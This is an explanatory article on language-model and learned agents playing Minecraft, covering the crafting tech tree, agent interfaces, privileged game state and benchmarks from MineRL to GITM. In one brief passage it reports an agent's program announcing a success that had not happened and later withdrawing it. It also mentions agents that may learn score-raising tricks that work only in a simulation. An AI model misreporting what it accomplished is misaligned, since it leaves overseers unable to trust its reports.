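# Language-model agents in Minecraft and other open-ended games: interfaces, benchmarks and what they show about planning

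## Minecraft as a test of planning, and three ways for a program to play it

Minecraft is a video game in which a player explores a world of cubes, breaks them for materials and builds with those materials. The Swedish studio Mojang released the full version in 2011, and it has since sold over 425 million copies, more than any other video game. Researchers have trained software to play it since the 2010s. Since 2023, many of them have used it to test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In these tests the model works as an agent, repeatedly reading observations, choosing actions and seeing the results. The agent's interface is the information it receives about the game and the set of actions it can take. A score in Minecraft depends on both the model and the interface, and much of the difficulty in this field is in separating their effects.

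### The game

The game generates each world from a number, the seed, which determines where the forests, caves and ore are. In survival mode the player starts with no items, 20 points of health and a hunger bar that only food refills. Monsters appear at night and in dark places. A player who dies returns to a starting point, leaving their items where they died, and the items disappear after five minutes. The player does not have to pursue any particular goal.

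A player gets logs by punching a tree and makes almost everything after that by crafting, which means arranging ingredients in a grid according to a recipe. Small recipes fit the two-by-two grid that every player carries. Tools need the three-by-three grid of a crafting table, and metal needs a furnace to smelt the ore. A pickaxe's material determines which blocks yield anything when mined. Any pickaxe can mine stone, iron ore needs a stone pickaxe or better, and gold ore and diamonds need an iron one. Researchers call the resulting order, from wood through stone and iron to diamond, the tech tree.

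The nearest thing to an ending in Minecraft is killing the Ender Dragon, which takes many steps. The player first builds a frame of obsidian, a black rock that forms where water meets lava, and lights it to open a portal to the Nether, an underworld full of fire. Fortresses there hold creatures called blazes, which drop rods that can be made into blaze powder. Endermen, tall creatures that teleport, drop ender pearls. The player combines pearls and powder to make Eyes of Ender, which fly toward the nearest stronghold when thrown. The stronghold is an underground structure containing an incomplete portal. Twelve eyes complete the portal, which leads to a third dimension, the End. There, ten crystals on top of pillars keep healing the dragon until the player destroys them. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) report that their agents killed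 the dragon, and count thirteen dependent steps from bare hands to the end of the game.

### The iron pickaxe, counted

The lower part of the tech tree is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a player with nothing wants an iron pickaxe. The dependencies look like this:

```
logs                               -> planks
planks                             -> crafting table, sticks
table + planks + sticks            -> wooden pickaxe
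wooden pickaxe + stone             -> cobblestone
table + cobblestone + sticks       -> stone pickaxe
table + cobblestone                -> furnace
stone pickaxe + iron ore           -> raw iron
furnace + raw iron + fuel          -> iron ingots
table + iron ingots + sticks       -> iron pickaxe
```

Every pickaxe takes two sticks and three units of its material, according to the Minecraft Wiki. A guide on WePC says that two planks make a batch of four sticks, so the six sticks for three pickaxes require four planks. A furnace takes eight cobblestones, according to Instructables' *Mining Ores (and Other Materials) in Minecraft*. It smelts one item in ten seconds, and a plank burns for fifteen, according to the fuel table in wiki.ronlab.site's *Smelting*, so smelting three pieces of raw iron takes two planks of fuel.

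| What the player makes | Planks | Cobblestones | Raw iron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting table | 4 | | |
| Sticks for three pickaxes | 4 | | |
| Wooden pickaxe | 3 | | |
| Stone pickaxe | | 3 | |
| Furnace | | 8 | |
| Fuel for three ingots | 2 | | |
| Iron pickaxe | | | 3 |
| Total | 13 | 11 | 3 |

One log gives four planks, so the materials needed are 4 logs, 11 cobblestones and 3 raw iron, which leaves three planks and two sticks over. Four logs is slightly more than the strict minimum, because the wooden pickaxe can be burned as fuel once the stone one is made, and it smelts one item.

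The player can build the furnace before or after finding iron, but needs a wooden pickaxe before mining cobblestone and a stone pickaxe before mining iron. According to wiki.ronlab.site's *Iron Ore*, a stone pickaxe breaks a block of iron ore in 1.15 seconds and yields one piece of raw iron, while a wooden pickaxe takes 7.5 seconds and yields nothing. A player who mines a vein of three blocks with the wooden pickaxe therefore spends 22.5 seconds destroying the ore they need, and it does not grow back. The blocks still break, so the only sign of the mistake is that the inventory has not changed.

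The best plan depends on where the player is as well as on the recipes. In the Java edition, which most researchers use, a toolsmith's chest in a village contains an iron pickaxe 41.2% of the time, so an agent that starts beside a village should look there before gathering wood.

### Planning, grounding and replanning

Planning means working out which steps a goal requires and ordering them so that the agent has the tools and ingredients for each step before starting it. Grounding means connecting words to what is in the world, for example by recognising which of the grey cubes ahead is iron ore or checking whether "I have three ingots" matches the inventory. Replanning means noticing that something has gone wrong, finding the cause and changing the remaining steps.

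An agent can be bad at any one of these and good at the others. Digging iron with a wooden pickaxe is a planning failure, even if the agent recognised the ore at once and walked straight to it. Another agent might write out the whole chain in the right order and still craft nothing because it treats a crafting table thirty blocks behind it as within reach, which is a grounding failure. Faldor and colleagues report a real grounding failure, in which an agent's program announced a success that had not happened. Its check missed the error, but the agent recovered by withdrawing the announcement two minutes later. Replanning fails when, say, the pickaxe wears out (a wooden one lasts 60 blocks) and the agent keeps sending the same mining command. After a death, the right response depends on how much time has passed, since the lost iron is worth going back for only while it still lies on the ground.

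A benchmark that records only whether the agent ended up with an iron pickaxe gives all of these agents a zero, along with an agent that has a perfect plan and a correct picture of its surroundings but terrible aim. Whether aim matters depends on the interface.

### A screen, a menu or a program

Consider one step of the chain, getting a piece of raw iron with a stone pickaxe already in the inventory.

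Some researchers have their agents play as a human does, seeing a picture and using a keyboard and mouse. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version in which four letter keys move the player, number keys select an item, the mouse turns the view, and holding the left button breaks the block in front. Mouse movements are divided into 1,800 bins, and their meaning changes with the context. *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (2025) equates half an hour of play with 36,000 steps, or 20 a second. At that rate, the 1.15 seconds of digging require the agent to hold the button down and keep the view steady for 23 steps in a row. Before digging, it has to pick out the ore from the surrounding stone, often in poor light, and get within reach of it. Afterwards, it has to walk over the dropped item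 to pick it up.

With this interface, the agent must do everything itself. That makes it the fairest comparison with a person when testing all skills at once, but a poor test of planning for any agent that has not mastered the controls. *Collaborating Action by Action* (2025), which introduces a Minecraft platform called MINDcraft, notes that control at this level has required extensive special training.

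A menu removes nearly all of that. The agent reads a text description of its situation and picks from a list of action primitives, ready-made actions that each combine many key presses. The description in *Orak* (2025), a benchmark built on several video games, is typical. It gives the type of terrain, the time of day, nearby blocks, health, hunger, position, the items in use and the inventory. In *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, for example, the agent chooses high-level actions such as "craft", "smelt" and "mine", and each one triggers a routine with a name like `mineBlock`.

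A single routine of this kind can cover a lot of work. *OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the `mineBlock` routine that came with Voyager, a well-known agent from 2023, as mining and collecting a requested number of blocks within a distance of 32. The routine handles the searching, walking, digging and picking up. The agent only has to decide what to get next, so a menu of such routines tests almost nothing but the tech tree. Most earlier work also reduced crafting to a simple function call, as *Plancraft* (2024) points out, whereas a human player has to put each ingredient in the right square. *Plancraft* is a set of crafting problems that restores this step.

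The remaining option is to let the agent write programs. The usual tool is Mineflayer, an open-source JavaScript library through which a program controls a Minecraft player. The agent writes a short program, the library carries it out, and text comes back with the result or an error. With the calls that Yuan and colleagues list, a program for one piece of raw iron might go as follows:

1. `bot.findBlock` returns the position of a block of iron ore.
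2. `bot.pathfinder.goto` walks the player there, around obstacles.
3. `bot.equip` puts the stone pickaxe in the player's hand.
4. `bot.dig` breaks the block.
5. A second `goto` takes the player to the dropped item.

Here `bot.dig` breaks one block, but does not choose a tool, approach the block or collect what falls. The library handles aiming, timing and route-finding, and leaves planning, tool choice, checking and debugging to the agent. The agent can still make the wooden-pickaxe mistake, because a program that skips step 3 can finish without an error and collect nothing. Yuan and colleagues likewise note that their own records of which programs work show only that a program ran to completion, not that it did what its author wanted.

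Yuan and colleagues rebuilt Voyager without its hand-written primitives, leaving only low-level calls like those above, and found that it could fail repeatedly at its first task, which is fixed in its code. This suggests that Voyager relied partly on those ready-made routines from the start, though the rebuilt version differs from the original and so doesn't show how good Voyager was.

Interfaces also differ in whether the game pauses while the model runs, and a slow model is at a disadvantage only if it doesn't. In *OpenKAGE* the game pauses, and each program gets a budget of between 5 and 150 seconds of game time. In the work of Faldor and colleagues, the game kept running. Each player had a program running only about 40% of the time, and stood idle for the rest while the model processed results and wrote the next program.

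Researchers sometimes use more than one of the three. In *Mine Odyssey* (2026), the agent sees screenshots, as a person would, but moves and turns by typed commands and switches to keyboard and mouse for on-screen menus.

### Privileged state

Step 1 of the program above gives the agent a large advantage that is easy to miss. A person looking for iron explores caves or digs tunnels until some ore comes into view. Mineflayer reads the game's data rather than the picture, so it can report the position of ore that no one has uncovered. Privileged state is game data that the agent receives but a human player could not see. Faldor and colleagues list it among the limits of their result, because their agents had access to blocks behind solid rock and to the dragon's internal state.

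Some designs try to remove this advantage. Yuan and colleagues compute what their agents see by tracing rays from the player's eyes. The rays stop at the first block they hit, reach at most 48 blocks, and cover 60 degrees to either side and 30 degrees up and down. A separate reading of the blocks directly around the body does pass through walls. Their list of calls also includes `findBlock`, which in standard Mineflayer searches through walls and so undoes much of the restriction imposed by the rays.

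*EviCraft* (2026) identifies this as a general problem. Its example is MineLand, an earlier Minecraft platform that limits how far the agent can see and instructs the model to look up only blocks in view. But the tools released with MineLand still select their targets from the full state of the world. Limiting what the model sees achieves little if it can call a tool that walks straight to hidden ore.

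An agent that knows where to find iron still has to make a stone pickaxe before it can mine the iron, so its results can still largely be used to judge how well it orders steps, but not how well it explores.

### A game that everyone has written about

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) chose Minecraft for *MineDojo*, a collection of tasks and data, because the game has no set reward or fixed storyline, which lets researchers pose thousands of different goals in one world. *Plancraft* adds that Minecraft is a commercial game for people, unlike the artificial environments that researchers build for AI, and that it has a wiki a model can draw on. For *MineDojo*, Fan and colleagues gathered 6,735 wiki pages, more than 340,000 Reddit posts, and over 730,000 narrated videos with 2.2 billion words of transcript.

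The amount of writing about Minecraft on the web helps people train agents but makes the agents harder to test. Language models learn from this text, so a model may produce the pickaxe chain in the right order from memory. A correct plan is therefore weak evidence that the model worked anything out, though a wrong plan is fairly strong evidence that it plans poorly, given how much it has read about the game. Faldor and colleagues accept that their run tests whether a model can turn what it knows into working programs, not whether it can play a game it has never seen.

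Reading about Minecraft does not guarantee that a model knows how the game works either. For *MineDojo*, Fan and colleagues had GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, write advice for some of the tasks, including bringing a pig into the Nether. The advice starts well, with finding a pig and putting it on a lead, but the next step is to right-click the portal to pull the pig through, an action that Minecraft does not have.

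## Learned players and the first benchmarks, from 2016

Before researchers tried language models in Minecraft, they trained neural networks to play it. Some networks learned by imitating recordings of people playing. Others used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward when something good happens, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to it. Both methods need a connection to the game, and researchers need a shared task to compare the results.

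### Project Malmo and MineRL

According to Microsoft, its Project Malmo consists of a mod (an add-on) for Minecraft's Java edition and code that lets a program sense the world and act in it. A small group of computer scientists tried it privately before Microsoft released it as open source in July 2016, as Linn (2016) reports in *Researchers use Minecraft for AI research*. *The Malmo Platform for Artificial Intelligence Experimentation* (Johnson et al., 2016) describes its intended uses, which range from navigation and survival to collaboration. Much of the early research, with Malmo or other software, took place in small custom-made worlds where an agent might have to find its way somewhere or place a few blocks, so results from one world are weak evidence of how an agent would do in another.

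MineRL, which builds on Malmo, added recordings of human play and a common goal. Guss, Houghton and colleagues (2019) report in *MineRL* that the recordings contain over 60 million pairs of a game state and the action a person took in it, which is more than 800 hours at 20 pairs a second. According to *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2019), each pair holds the picture on the screen, the inventory, the player's health and similar data, along with the key presses and mouse movements. Crafting appears as a single action.

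Entrants in the 2019 competition had to obtain a diamond, at the top of the tech tree, with limited practice, using the recordings to begin learning. No team obtained one, and the organisers planned to set the same task again, according to *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Further diamond competitions followed in 2020 and 2021.

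### MineDojo: thousands of tasks and a dragon

By 2022 Fan and colleagues thought a single goal was too narrow. Their MineDojo has 1,581 tasks that a program can check from the state of the game, in four categories (survival, harvesting, tech tree and combat). The MineRL diamond challenge is one of them. Another 1,560 tasks are creative, such as building a haunted house with a zombie inside, and have no simple test of success. The team wrote 216 of these, took 1,042 from YouTube tutorials and generated 302 with GPT-3. MineDojo also lets agents enter the Nether and the End, whereas MineRL had supported only the ordinary world.

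In one task, "Playthrough", the agent starts with nothing in a new world and has to kill the Ender Dragon. Fan and colleagues expected this to take hundreds of thousands of steps and called it one of their "moonshot goals". It still looked distant in April 2025, when the computer scientist Jeff Clune, in Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft*, named it as an even bigger target than diamonds.

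Fan and colleagues collected videos, wiki pages and forum posts, but used only the videos in their own experiments. Writing code to reward progress is laborious for one task and hopeless for thousands, so they trained a network called MineCLIP to score how well a video clip matches a piece of text. The training data was 640,000 clips of 16 seconds, each paired with the words spoken over it. While an agent practises, MineCLIP compares the agent's last 16 frames with the written goal, and the score serves as the reward.

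They tried this on 12 short tasks. On the eight that a program could check, the agents also received a reward for success. They did about as well overall as agents trained with hand-written rewards, but results varied widely by task. MineCLIP's agents successfully hunted a cow in 83.5% of attempts, against 48.3% with the hand-written reward, but sheared a sheep in only 12.1%, against 52.3%. On the four creative tasks, such as digging a hole, MineCLIP was used both to reward the agents and to judge the results. Its ratings agreed almost perfectly with human ones on 200 recordings per task. This supports using it as a judge, but recordings selected by people may not include the odd behaviour an agent can discover when it is trained to increase a score.

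These agents took instructions in words. When Fan and colleagues asked their agent to hunt a pig, a task it had not practised, it succeeded 1.3% of the time. Further training raised its success rate to 46%.

### VPT: learning from videos without key presses

An online video shows what happened on the screen but not which keys the player pressed, and a network that imitates people needs both. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, a project at OpenAI, filled in the missing keys as follows:

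1. They paid people to play while software recorded every key press and mouse movement.
2. On 1,962 hours of these recordings they trained an inverse dynamics model, a network that watches a stretch of video and infers the action at each moment.
3. They found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video online and filtered out segments with logos, webcam pictures or the wrong game mode, which left about 70,000 hours.
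4. They ran the inverse dynamics model over those 70,000 hours to label them with actions.
5. They trained a second network to predict the next action from the video so far. This network can play the game, because the game can carry out each action it predicts.

The labelling network needs little data because it uses frames from after each action as well as before it. If the view swings left between two frames, the mouse moved left, whatever the player intended. The network estimates p(a<sub>t</sub> | o<sub>1</sub>, …, o<sub>T</sub>), the probability of an action at time t given all T frames of the clip. The playing network estimates π(a<sub>t</sub> | o<sub>1</sub>, …, o<sub>t</sub>), using only the frames up to time t, so it has to infer what the person is trying to do. The labelling network predicted 90.6% of key presses correctly on recordings it had not seen. Later tests suggested that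 about 100 hours of labelled play would have been enough.

VPT plays with the same controls as a person, taking 20 actions a second and dragging ingredients into the crafting grid with the mouse. Trial and error alone has almost no chance of working with these controls, because getting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row. An agent that attacks with probability 1/2 at each step would succeed with probability (1/2)<sup>60</sup>, about one in 10<sup>18</sup>.

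Imitation solved that problem, but the network did not get far up the tech tree. In an hour of play it made 0.19 crafting tables on average, while the paid players made 5.44. Baker and colleagues trained it further on videos of the opening minutes of a game. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The reinforcement learning took about 1.3 million games of up to ten minutes each, or more than twenty years of play.

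The finished agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of games, found diamonds in almost 20% and crafted a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. The rates for people with the same goal were 57%, 15% and 12%. The figure of 24,000 actions often quoted with this result refers to human players. A proficient player usually needs more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to make a diamond pickaxe. The agent's games ended after ten minutes, so it had at most 12,000 actions.

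Every stage of training was necessary. An agent trained by reinforcement learning from a random network never reliably collected logs. One that started from the imitating network, but without the extra training on opening minutes, got as far as making furnaces but never smelted iron. The team also had to penalise the agent for drifting away from the behaviour it had imitated. Without that penalty, it lost the skills needed for later steps while practising the earlier ones, and got no further than crafting tables. The successful agent even learned to burn its wooden pickaxe as fuel. But the researchers had built the order of the items into the rewards, so its progress to diamond tools is better evidence of skill than of planning.

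### DreamerV3: practice inside a learned model

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, a program that learns without human recordings. It builds a simulation from its own play as it goes, and improves its behaviour inside that simulation.

DreamerV3 has three networks. The world model compresses each picture into a compact code and predicts, for a given action, the next code, the reward and whether the game will end. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from a situation, and the actor chooses actions. DreamerV3 stores its experience as it plays. In training, the world model and the actor start from stored moments and simulate about 16 steps of play without the game, which the paper calls imagination. The actor becomes more likely to choose actions that lead to more reward than the critic estimated.

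Sixteen steps is 0.8 seconds of play, and a diamond is many minutes away. The critic has to bridge the gap, and it learns to do so from this target:

```
R(t) = r(t) + γ c(t) [ (1 − λ) v(t) + λ R(t+1) ]
```

Here r is the predicted reward, v is the critic's estimate, and c is 0 if the game ends and 1 otherwise. The parameter λ sets how much weight goes to the imagined future rather than to the critic's estimate. At the last imagined step, R equals v. Over many rounds of training, the value of an iron pickaxe spreads backwards to the situations that lead to one. It shrinks by a factor of γ = 0.997 with each step, so a reward one minute (1,200 steps) ahead counts for less than 3% of its full value.

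That is probably one reason why the intermediate rewards matter so much. In each game, DreamerV3 receives one point the first time it obtains each of 12 items, from a log to a diamond. No one shows it how to get the items or how many of each it needs, but the list of rewards marks out the route to a diamond. The actor learns from imagined play, but in the real game it picks each action directly, without looking ahead.

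The game was also easier than the one VPT played. Crafting was a ready-made action, and the agent received its inventory as numbers. Hafner and colleagues adopted a block-breaking setting from *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) because an agent that chooses its actions partly at random struggles to hold a key down for long. For a similar reason, they kept the jump key pressed for 200 milliseconds each time.

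Training ran for 100 million steps, about 58 days of play at normal speed. With 64 copies of the game running at once, it took nine days on a single graphics processor. Hafner and colleagues trained ten agents this way, and each found at least one diamond during training, while agents trained with three other algorithms found none. But even at the end of training, DreamerV3 got a diamond in only 0.4% of games.

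### Dreamer 4: no practice in the game at all

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained an agent called Dreamer 4 without letting it play the real game. Their motive was robotics, where letting a half-trained machine practise can be dangerous. Dreamer 4 learns only from 2,541 hours of recordings by VPT's paid players. It first trains a world model of two billion parameters, much larger than its predecessors, to predict the video from the actions. Next it learns to imitate the players on 20 tasks and to predict the rewards for them. Finally it practises those tasks inside the world model. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, likens this to how developers train language models, which also learn from a large body of human data before reinforcement learning. The survey adds that the larger world model is slower to run.

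This method depends on an accurate simulation, since the agent could otherwise learn tricks that work only in the simulation. To test its accuracy, a person tried 16 tasks inside the simulated game, including building a wall and riding a boat, and could complete 14, compared with five in the best earlier model. Dreamer 4's simulation has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes change for no reason.

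In the test, Dreamer 4 played the real game for an hour at a time with a screen, mouse and keyboard, crafting by hand as VPT did. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of games, made an iron one in 29% and obtained diamonds in 0.7%. Gemma 3, a model pretrained on images and text, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games after Hafner and colleagues fine-tuned it to imitate the same recordings. The version of VPT that had only imitated videos rarely made anything more advanced than sticks.

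The paper also describes Dreamer 4 as using 100 times less data than VPT. That ratio is based on all 270,000 hours of video that Baker and colleagues found. The ratio is about 28 if we count only the 70,000 hours they kept for training.

| Player | Training | Crafting | Length of game | Games with a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, after reinforcement learning | 70,000 hours of video, then 1.3 million games | By mouse | 10 minutes | Almost 20% |
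| DreamerV3 | 100 million steps of its own play | Ready-made action | 30 minutes | 0.4% |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours of recorded play | By mouse | 60 minutes | 0.7% |

The methods can't be ranked by these percentages, because the players had different controls and time limits and very different amounts of practice. VPT found diamonds far more often than Dreamer 4 in a sixth of the time, but only after practising for more than a million games.

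### Skill without instructions

These trained agents could fell trees, dig and craft from screen images, but a person could not ask them for something new. Baker and colleagues say that their model cannot be asked to do specific tasks, and that adding video captions to its training made it only weakly steerable. STEVE-1, later built on VPT, follows short written instructions. DreamerV3 pursues the 12 items on its reward list. Dreamer 4 can switch between its 20 tasks, but it receives each as a code rather than a sentence, and in the diamond test it followed a fixed sequence of tasks written by the researchers. Getting any of these agents to build a Nether portal and bring back blaze rods would probably have required new rewards or recordings, and then more training.

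Language models, by contrast, could write out steps towards a goal given in plain English without any practice in the game, but they could not carry out those steps. In 2022, Fan and colleagues suggested having GPT-3 write the steps for a long task and passing them to MineCLIP one at a time as goals for a trained player, but they did not try it. The agents that followed in 2023, including Voyager, used a language model to decide what to do next and other software to control the movements.

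## Language models that plan over fixed skills, 2023

In 2023 several groups combined a language model, used as a planner, with a controller that carries out its plans. The planner splits a goal such as "obtain a diamond" into ordered sub-goals, and the controller turns each sub-goal into movements. Some controllers are neural networks trained on gameplay, and others are scripts written by a programmer. Both kinds have a set of skills fixed before the game starts, so the planner can choose "mine cobblestone" or "craft a furnace" but cannot add new skills.

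With this division, a network like VPT only has to complete one sub-goal at a time, rather than get from a distant goal to individual key presses. The drawback is that each sub-goal is another chance to fail. If a plan has ten sub-goals, each succeeds 80% of the time and the agent gets one try at each, it completes all ten in only about 11% of games (0.8<sup>10</sup>). The agent's response to a failure therefore matters about as much as its first plan.

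The planners were OpenAI models, mainly Codex and GPT-3.5. They could recall Minecraft's recipes but often miscounted materials, and many of the components described below exist to catch such mistakes. Models from 2026 need far fewer of these components. For example, the Gemini 4 Argon agents of Faldor and colleagues killed the Ender Dragon without a human-written planner, curriculum or skill library.

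### DEPS: repairing a plan after it fails

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select*, built an agent called DEPS that expects its first plan to be wrong. Codex writes each plan as a short program, and each line names the item wanted, the materials and the tool. The paper includes the full log of a game in which the goal was a diamond. The first plan had eight steps. It called for two cobblestones where a stone pickaxe takes three, and for mining the diamond with that stone pickaxe, which cannot be done. The first mistake played out like this:

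1. The controller completed six steps and failed on the seventh, crafting the stone pickaxe.
2. The descriptor, a piece of ordinary software, turned the game's data into text. It listed the steps that had succeeded, the one that had failed, and the inventory: 7 planks, 2 sticks, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, 2 cobblestones and 5 blocks of dirt.
3. The explainer, a language model that had seen a few worked examples, gave the cause. The recipe needs three cobblestones and the agent had two.
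4. The planner wrote a new program starting from the current inventory: mine one more cobblestone, craft the stone pickaxe, mine the diamond.

The revised plan still contained the second mistake, and the agent found it only by failing again. The next plan added an iron pickaxe but no furnace. Later versions had too few cobblestones for the furnace, left out the crafting table that the agent was carrying, smelted one iron ingot instead of three, and ran out of sticks. Codex needed seven revisions in all, and its input limit allowed only seven or eight. Most of these mistakes did not come from gaps in its knowledge of the game. For example, the plan that smelted one ingot also contained the line for the pickaxe, which correctly listed three.

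The last part of DEPS is the selector, which chooses between sub-goals that the agent could pursue in any order. If the plan needs both coal and iron ore, the agent should start with whichever it can get sooner. If it needs wood in a savanna, it should cut the acacia in front of it and not go looking for an oak. Wang and colleagues trained a network to estimate, from the current view, how many steps each sub-goal would take. Writing μ(g, s) for this estimate for sub-goal g in state s, the selector picks g with probability

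```
p(g) = exp(−μ(g, s)) / Σ exp(−μ(g′, s))
```

where the sum covers every sub-goal that is currently possible. If one estimate is lower than another by 1, the selector is e, or about 2.7, times as likely to pick that sub-goal. The authors also tried choosing by how well the view matched the words of the sub-goal, using MineCLIP among other networks. That worked less well, perhaps because an oak on the far side of a canyon matches "chop a tree" perfectly. With four sub-goals to choose between, their selector raised the success rate by 32.6 percentage points over a fixed order.

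### What DEPS achieved, and where it failed

In each of the 71 test tasks, the agent had to obtain one item from the Overworld, Minecraft's ordinary world. Time limits ranged from two and a half to ten minutes, and the agent tried each task at least 30 times. DEPS succeeded in 48.6% of attempts on average, compared with 39.4% without the selector. The best of five earlier planning methods reached 25.8% with the same controller and language model. DEPS succeeded in about 80% of attempts at wooden items and 14% of attempts at iron tools. It obtained a diamond in 0.59% of games.

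Success on long tasks depended heavily on revising the plan. The agent made iron tools in 0.5% of attempts with no revisions, 1.9% with up to five, and 13.8% with no limit.

Wang and colleagues also tested DEPS with different language models. They report that it did almost equally well with each one, but this is true only of the easier tasks. In the group of tasks that included minecarts and iron doors, DEPS succeeded 16.4% of the time with GPT-4 and 5.2% with ChatGPT. Knowledge of the game could matter more than model size. With Meta's open model Llama 2, DEPS made a stone pickaxe in 50% of attempts using the 70-billion-parameter version and in 80% using a 13-billion-parameter version that the team had trained further on text about Minecraft.

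The diamond result says more about the controller than about the planner. Wang and colleagues measured the controller's skills separately:

| Skill | Time allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mine one oak log | 30 seconds | 39% |
| Mine one cobblestone with a pickaxe | 30 seconds | 95% |
| Mine three iron ore with a stone pickaxe | 2.5 minutes | 16% |
| Mine one diamond with an iron pickaxe | 10 minutes | 35% |

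Multiplying these four rates gives about 2%, without counting crafting failures. This estimate is rough, because the agent can retry a failed skill but also needs more than one log and has only ten minutes in total. Still, it shows that even a perfect plan would seldom have produced a diamond.

In a text-only version of Minecraft, which has recipes and mining rules but no movement, DEPS reached the diamond 50% of the time. With a perfect controller, it did so 60% of the time. The controller thus explains most of the gap between the 0.59% success rate with the trained controller and 100%, but the planner also failed about half the time on a chain of recipes that players have documented many times.

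### Plan4MC: searching a graph of skills

Codex had to keep track of quantities while the game was running. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Skill Reinforcement Learning and Planning for Open-World Long-Horizon Tasks*, gave that job to an ordinary search program in their agent, Plan4MC. They used a language model only beforehand. ChatGPT wrote an entry for each of 55 skills, giving what the skill uses up, what else must be present and what it produces:

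```
stone_pickaxe
  consume:  3 cobblestone, 2 stick
  require:  crafting_table_nearby
  obtain:   1 stone_pickaxe
```

The team found mistakes in six of the 55 entries and corrected them by hand. The entries form a graph, because skills need things that other skills produce. The program plans by working backwards through this graph from the goal. It keeps a running inventory and adds a skill to the plan once that inventory contains everything the skill needs. After the agent tries a skill, the program searches again from the agent's actual inventory. In one game where the goal was a bed, an attempt to collect wool failed, so the next plan began with finding another sheep.

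The skills themselves came from reinforcement learning, without recordings of people. Training goes badly if the target is far away, because an agent acting at random almost never reaches it and so never earns a reward. In 500 steps, such an agent got about five blocks from where it started. Yuan and colleagues therefore separated finding a thing from using it:

- Finding skills explore until the target turns up. One network chooses where to go next and earns a reward for each new ten-by-ten square it visits, and a second network does the walking.
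- Manipulation skills, such as milking a cow or cutting a log, start with the target nearby. Their rewards come partly from MineCLIP.
- Crafting skills are single commands and need no training.

Training took seven million steps in total, or about four days of play at normal speed, compared with 100 million for DreamerV3.

The 40 test tasks needed plans of 25 skills on average and 121 at most. To see what the search contributed, Yuan and colleagues also ran ChatGPT as a live planner with the same trained skills, telling it the result after each step. The last column below shows Plan4MC's results when it planned at the start and stopped at the first failed skill.

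| Tasks | Plan4MC | ChatGPT planning live | Plan4MC, no replanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden items | 41.7% | 26.0% | 18.3% |
| Stone items | 29.3% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Iron items | 26.7% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Animals and food | 32.0% | 24.7% | 13.3% |

ChatGPT did nearly as well as the graph on the animal tasks, most of which need fewer than ten steps, but far worse on the long tasks. The comparison slightly favours the graph because people had checked it against Minecraft's data, though the team also added rules to ChatGPT's instructions to prevent its most common errors. The last column shows the effect of replanning separately from that of planning. The plans there were correct, but an agent that followed them without retrying anything never made a stone or iron item.

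These tasks were easier than they would be in the normal game. Agents began many of them with tools in the inventory, ores broke at ten times the normal speed, and cows and sheep appeared within 30 blocks. Plan4MC made an iron pickaxe in 17% of attempts under these conditions. The paper also shows a game in which Plan4MC made one after starting with an empty inventory and an initial plan of 117 steps. Plan4MC was not tested on obtaining a diamond.

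### GITM: recipes, scripts and a memory

*Ghost in the Minecraft* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes GITM, which combines a backward search like Plan4MC's with a language model that keeps running during the game. GITM uses GPT-3.5 for all three parts of the language work.

The decomposer takes a goal and fills in a form with the item, the quantity, the materials, the tool and a few lines of advice. It draws on recipes and Minecraft wiki pages that the software looks up, and its instructions tell it not to rely purely on its own knowledge. Each material and tool then becomes a new goal with its own form. For an iron pickaxe, the result is a tree of goals that ends in logs, which require nothing. The agent completes everything beneath a goal before the goal itself. The correct order therefore comes mostly from the procedure and the recipes.

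The planner handles one sub-goal at a time by choosing from a short list of structured actions, such as `explore`, `approach`, `mine` and `craft`. To compile the list, the team had GPT-3.5 break 3,141 MineDojo tasks into small steps and then merged the most frequent ones. When an action fails, the planner receives the reason, explains the failure and plans new actions from that point.

The memory holds sequences of actions that have worked. After five successes at a sub-goal, GPT-3.5 condenses the sequences into one general plan, which the planner receives the next time that sub-goal comes up. Zhu and colleagues filled the memory before the tests by having the agent practise sub-goals one at a time. This took two days on a 32-core computer without a graphics processor.

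GITM obtained a diamond within ten minutes in 67.5% of 40 games, which with so few games is uncertain by about 15 points either way. The team then added the parts one by one:

| Version of GITM | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and structured actions only | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| + decomposition into sub-goals | 67.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| + feedback after each action | 77.5% | 20% | 5% |
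| + wiki and recipe text | 100% | 57.5% | 35% |
| + memory | 100% | 95% | 67.5% |

Zhu and colleagues also report that GITM obtained all 262 items in what they call the Overworld technology tree. They exclude items that a player can get only by trading, from treasure chests, from special structures or with one particular enchantment. The tests had no time limit, and the team ran up to 200 games per item, stopping once the agent had succeeded at least twice. It made rabbit stew once in 200 games and a golden apple in 1% of games. The result therefore shows that GITM obtained each item at least once but doesn't establish that it could make any item on request.

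GITM's interface did a great deal of the work. It supplied:

- simulated laser beams, spaced every five degrees, that identify the objects they hit, in place of a picture of the game;
- a map of the blocks within ten units of the agent, for finding routes (the team says it took care not to let the agent find ore through rock this way);
- the agent's exact location, depth, health, inventory and surrounding terrain type;
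- a route-finding program that can walk, jump, drop down and place blocks underfoot to climb;
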